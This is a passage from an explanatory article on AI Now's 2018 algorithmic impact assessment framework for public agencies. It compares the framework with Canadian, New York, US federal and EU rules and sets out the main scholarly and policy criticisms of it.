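New York State's governor signed a law on state agencies' automated systems in December 2024. It would have required an agency to test a covered system for accuracy and bias before using it and at least every two years afterwards, publish the results, and send them to the governor and legislative leaders. If the assessment found discriminatory outcomes, the agency would have had to stop using the system. In early 2025, lawmakers changed the act to focus on an inventory of state AI and the disclosure of automated hiring tools. The comparison below uses the act as signed, before those changes.

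An April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to complete an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI, broadly a system whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using any system that does not meet the requirements unless a senior official grants a waiver.

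Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess how certain high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must identify who is likely to be harmed, describe the human oversight, plan what to do if the harm occurs, and then send the results to a regulator. Public bodies do not yet have to do this because the Council adopted amendments on 29 June 2026 that postponed the duties for the relevant category of systems to 2 December 2027, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

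None of these three texts credits AI Now. Impact assessment was already familiar from environmental and privacy law, so the shared term is weak evidence that they drew on AI Now's framework. The table compares the rules with the framework's five elements.

| Element | Canada | New York State, as signed in 2024 | US memorandum, 2025 | EU AI Act, Article 27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-assessment | Scored questionnaire before production | Before use, then at least every two years | Before use of high-impact AI | Before first use of certain high-risk systems |
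| Researcher access | Expert review from Level II; no continuing access | None | Review inside the agency | None |
| Public notice | Full results online | Results online, with some redactions | Yearly inventory; agencies need not publish assessments | Public bodies put a summary in an EU database, with exceptions for policing and migration |
| Comment | No formal period; questions about consultation | None | Agencies seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate | None required |
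| Challenge to the assessment | None; people may contest a decision | None | None; people may appeal a decision | No dedicated procedure; anyone may complain to a regulator about a breach of the Act |

The European complaint comes closest to the due process challenge AI Now proposed, because a resident could report a public body that had skipped its assessment. The regulator would still decide how to respond. New York's original act came closest to AI Now's proposed power to stop a system, but it let the agency that wanted to use the system decide whether it was discriminatory.

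## Criticisms of the framework and the answers to them

Few critics of algorithmic impact assessments address the 2018 report directly. Most write about assessments in general, or about private companies, so some of their objections apply to AI Now's framework more than others.

### Unforeseen harms

In testimony to Canada's parliament, Christian Sandvig, a University of Michigan researcher known for his work on auditing algorithms, divided the harms of algorithms into those people can foresee and those they cannot, and said he feared that the second group was large (transcript on openparliament.ca). He said the proposals he had seen assumed that some assessment was possible, even though many scandals involved results that nobody had wanted. He allowed that an assessment might push a developer to think harder and build a different system, but he found it hard to imagine anyone foreseeing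 some of these results.

Sandvig was talking about assessments in general and did not name AI Now in this answer. Reisman and colleagues had cited his work on auditing to support researcher access. They expected access would "almost certainly need to be ongoing", because the technology, the research methods and the setting all change. They also suggested that an agency say in advance what it would do if a system behaved in an unexpected and harmful way. With continuing research and regular renewal, the framework does not depend entirely on a correct prediction at the start.

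The renewal rule allows a minimal update when nothing significant has changed, but an unforeseen harm can come to light without any change in the system or its setting. Someone would then have to argue that the discovery itself created a new need for outside research. Researchers who arrive after deployment are also too late to protect the first people harmed.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders can find problems developers miss. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) points to the Gender Shades project, in which Joy Buolamwini and others showed that commercial facial recognition was least accurate on the faces of darker-skinned women. A follow-up a year later found that the systems in the original study were significantly less biased than a comparison group it had not covered. These were company products, and the auditors had no formal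 access to them or power to demand changes. Still, the result is better evidence for AI Now's provision for outside research than for anyone's ability to predict harm.

Sandvig's objection also leaves out harms that people can easily foresee. In *Assembling Accountability*, Data & Society notes that facial recognition can harm people both by failing, as when a false match leads to a wrongful arrest, and by working as designed, as when it deters people from joining a protest. The effect on protesters is easy to predict, but getting an agency to count it as a harm is more difficult.

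### Impacts and harms

Metcalf and colleagues distinguish a harm, which a person suffers, from an impact, which is the measure an assessment uses to represent it. In Data & Society's example of a hiring algorithm, the impact is a difference in error rates between men and women, and the harm is that someone unfairly loses the chance of a job. Institutions need impacts because they need something they can compare and act on. But impacts are standardised while harms depend on people's circumstances, so an impact can stop matching the harm it represents.

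Assessors tend to find what they have tools to measure. In the United States, researchers on algorithmic fairness have concentrated on disparities between the groups protected by Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. Metcalf and colleagues argue that these categories do not cover all discrimination, and that algorithms can cause harms other than discrimination. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. An agency could reduce a measured disparity without improving the lives of the people affected.

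Their main public-sector example is the child welfare tool in Allegheny County. It predicted whether someone would report a child again if staff screened out the first report, and whether the child would go into foster care if staff screened it in. As Virginia Eubanks had pointed out in *Automating Inequality*, both outcomes record how the community and the authorities respond to a family, not whether abuse occurred. If those responses are biased, the tool learns the bias, and an assessor who accepts its predictions as a neutral measure of harm will repeat the mistake.

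Metcalf and colleagues also describe a human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned in 2018 on its role in the conflict in Myanmar. The consultants reported effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression, but did not mention the refugee crisis, in which 650,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. Unlike the assessments AI Now proposed, this was a private company's study of past events, but it shows how an assessment can follow a recognised method and still leave out the most important harm.

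No method can prove that an assessment is complete. Checking whether it has found all the harms requires an independent list of them, which usually comes from another assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call this the "assessor's regress". In their view, the regress ends when regulators, developers, affected communities and outside investigators agree that an assessment has covered enough, because none of these groups has the knowledge or authority to decide that alone.

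Critics cite AI Now's framework as an early proposal to make agencies answer to the public and, through the agencies, force vendors to be more transparent. The framework already gives communities some say in how a system is judged, since an agency must show a net benefit in light of the communities' goals, but the agency still draws up the list of harms.

The 2018 report's own example of an assessment that failed is the environmental assessment for a Corpus Christi highway, which missed the harm to a Black neighbourhood. The example supports notice and comment less than Reisman and colleagues suggest, because federal environmental law already provides for public comment. Their source, a 2015 press release from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, describes the outcome as the resolution of an "environmental justice complaint". The residents got their settlement by contesting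 what officials had done, so the case is a better argument for the framework's due process challenge.

### What an assessment regime needs

Data & Society's ten components offer a way to check the framework for gaps. The table sets each one against the 2018 report.

| Component | What a regime has to settle | AI Now's framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of legitimacy | Which law or accepted norm stands behind it | Government purchasing rules, with New York City's as the model |
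| Actor and forum | Who must explain a system, and who can demand changes | The agency explains; an oversight body or court hears challenges |
| Catalysing event | What triggers an assessment | A plan to acquire a system |
| Time frame | When the assessment takes place | Before the agency commits itself, then at regular intervals |
| Public access | What outsiders can read | All four of the agency's disclosures |
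| Public consultation | Whom the agency asks | Affected communities first, then anyone who comments |
| Method | How assessors predict effects | Largely left to the agency |
| Assessors | Who does the work, and how independent they are | Agency staff, with outside researchers after deployment |
| Impacts | What assessors measure | Inaccuracy, bias and harms that the agency identifies in advance |
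| Harms and redress | What people can do about harm they suffer | A challenge to the system or its assessment; individual appeals optional |

The framework covers every component in the table at least partly, but it offers little on method or on redress for individuals. Data & Society also lists ways each component can fail. Consultation can be a formality, or depend on unpaid work by people with little time. Comparing a project with a world without it can favour the project, because its promised benefits seem more certain than the alternative. Checklists and closed questionnaires don't require assessors to look at real-world effects. This criticism applies more to Canada's questionnaire than to AI Now's self-assessment.

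Data & Society groups AI Now's framework with Canada's scheme, though it says its aim is not to call any one proposal inadequate. It concludes that assessments of this type mainly address a lack of transparency. They do not necessarily prevent later harms such as racial bias in policing, but they may help advocates fight those harms through public pressure or lawsuits. This conclusion seems right for Canada's scheme, but it undersells AI Now's framework, which would give researchers continuing access to look for such bias and give the public a way to act on their findings.

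Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) later defended assessments on similar grounds in *A relationship and not a thing*. A common account of accountability has two parties, a developer who must explain a system and a regulator who can demand changes. Metcalf and colleagues argue that the regulator will gradually adopt the developer's priorities unless the public, as a third party, can contest the regulator's judgements. Environmental law in the United States lets members of the public challenge an inadequate assessment in court. Data & Society gives the example of the Dakota Access pipeline, whose environmental assessment a court found inadequate.

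The 2022 paper is mainly about private developers and US courts, but it points to an obstacle to the challenges that AI Now's 2018 report would let affected people and the wider public bring. American courts generally require a plaintiff to have suffered a particular injury. Robert Williams could sue the Detroit police over their use of facial recognition because they had wrongly arrested him. Someone who objected only to the biased data behind the software would have had no clear legal route. Some challenges under AI Now's framework would come before a system had injured anyone, so a legislature would probably have to give residents an explicit right to bring them in court.

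### Honesty in self-assessment

Andrew Selbst, whose 2017 proposal for police departments anticipated AI Now's, became more doubtful about what assessments could achieve in companies. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst (2021) gives them two purposes: to make developers consider social effects early enough to reduce them, and to leave a record of decisions and tests that policymakers can learn from. Only the developers have the information and expertise to carry out the assessments, so they will always have some discretion over how to do so. A company that wants to avoid liability and make a profit can use that discretion to comply on paper while undermining the purpose of the rule.

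Selbst expects early mitigation to be difficult in the short term. He still supports assessments because the public knows that algorithms may do harm but cannot tell which design choices cause which problems, and even partial records from incomplete compliance would help. He thinks the requirement could also help change the industry's culture over time. He does not expect private assessors to solve the problem of incentives, since they would depend for business on the companies they assess.

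Selbst limits the argument to private firms and says assessments by public bodies need a separate discussion. Part of the argument still applies to public bodies, because companies build most of the systems that agencies use. An agency can require a vendor to waive trade secrecy, as AI Now proposed, but a waiver does not give the agency results from tests the vendor chose not to run.

Agencies have reasons to go easy on themselves, even without a profit motive. New and Castro (2018), in *How Policymakers Can Foster Algorithmic Accountability*, observe that an agency does not directly bear the consequences of its bad decisions. A biased parole algorithm hurts the prisoners who stay in prison, while the court system loses very little. Metcalf and colleagues find a similar weakness in privacy impact assessments, where US agencies study their own projects and then declare the study adequate.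 An organisation that judges itself in this way can end up deciding what the law requires of it.

Reisman and colleagues themselves warned that, without oversight, an assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget", and compared this to a common complaint about workplace training on sexual harassment. Their remedy was the due process challenge. No government has adopted it in the form they proposed, so there is no direct evidence that it would prevent this problem.

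The record of environmental assessments gives reason for caution about the framework. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) cites research on how the US environmental process has helped development projects go ahead and how the World Bank has used environmental assessments to "greenwash" exploitative ones. It also observes that public participation is not the same as accountability to the public, and that assessing an impact does not necessarily mean addressing a harm. Both points apply to AI Now's comment period, since an agency could read every comment and change nothing. They apply less to the challenge process, which would let people challenge the agency before an outside body.

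### Human and algorithmic decisions

Joshua New and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, published a paper on 21 May 2018, six weeks after AI Now's report. They argue that rules requiring algorithms to be transparent or explainable hold software to a standard that people do not have to meet. Taxi drivers do not report why they passed a passenger by, and employers do not publish their notes on every application, although both may discriminate by race. New and Castro say that if a decision is important enough to need an explanation, it should need one whether a person or an algorithm makes it. They add that an organisation can avoid a rule that covers only algorithms by using people instead, who may make worse decisions.

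They add several practical objections:

- Disclosing source code may reveal little, because even the developers of some complex systems cannot explain the results.
- It would let competitors copy the software and help people to cheat it.
- The most accurate systems are often the hardest to explain, so a duty to explain can become a duty to use less accurate software.

New and Castro discuss AI Now's proposal by name and favourably, citing the preliminary version that the institute posted on 21 February 2018. None of the criticism above is aimed at impact assessments. They list impact assessment among the ways an organisation can find and correct harm, and recommend requiring public agencies to carry out "thorough and ongoing" assessments of algorithms used in decisions with serious social or economic consequences, such as who receives benefits. In one of their examples, the Department of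 Veterans Affairs assesses a diagnostic algorithm before adopting it and again after a year of use.

Their concession on criminal justice goes further than AI Now's framework. They think it may be right to require any algorithm that influences a judge's decision to be open-source, because market pressure is weak in criminal justice and openness is central to the justice system. Reisman and colleagues had thought that researchers could study many systems without seeing the code.

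New and Castro's main disagreement with AI Now is over who gets to intervene, and when. They want existing regulators to act mainly after an algorithm has broken a law and caused significant harm, with lighter penalties for operators who took care. They say only that agencies should "potentially" publish their assessments, and they don't propose a way for the public to contest one. They also reject new regulators devoted solely to algorithms, an objection that could extend to the government-wide oversight body AI Now suggested.

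New and Castro's comparison with human decisions has some force against a framework that covers only automated systems. The 2018 report illustrates the need for group-level study with New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police officers made the decisions. That could justify studying more human decisions in the same way, but hardly studying fewer algorithms. They also give a reason to treat software differently. One biased loan officer misjudges a handful of applications a week, whereas a flawed algorithm can misjudge hundreds across a whole branch.

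### Effects on decisions

These arguments would matter less if there were good evidence that assessments change what agencies do. In 2021 *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* found too little empirical research to show whether assessments would be effective, or even desirable. The 2026 study of Canada's federal AI register does not supply that evidence, because it examined what departments disclosed, not whether an assessment had led them to change or abandon a system.

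A German case is more encouraging. In April 2020 the public health authority announced plans for a COVID-19 contact-tracing app. European law required a data protection impact assessment. An interest group published its own before the official one appeared, scientists wrote an open letter, and the authority changed how the app would handle data, according to Data & Society. The change followed a wider public outcry, so it is impossible to say how much the group's assessment contributed. The case does show that a government can respond to detailed outside criticism of a system it is still planning, which is what AI Now hoped its comment period would achieve.

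### AI Now's later position

The 2018 report says that algorithmic impact assessments will not be "a panacea", and it repeats AI Now's call for core public agencies to stop using unaudited black box systems. In January 2020, AI Now's blog published an article by Tranae' Moran about how the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers had stopped facial recognition in their building and now wanted a moratorium on all residential use.

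*Algorithmic Accountability for the Public Sector* (2021), a joint study by AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Open Government Partnership, reviewed the first wave of algorithmic accountability policies around the world. It concluded that binding legal rules and clear incentives for institutions help put these policies into practice. The 2018 report had likewise relied on legal challenge, because AI Now did not trust agencies to police themselves.

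In 2023 AI Now's *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* argued that a policy built around audits could entrench the power of technology companies and draw attention away from structural remedies. This does not reject impact assessments as such, because an audit usually has the narrower purpose of examining how a system performs. But the 2018 framework gave outside auditors an important role, and the 2023 argument implies that their findings will achieve little unless someone has the power to restrict or refuse the system.
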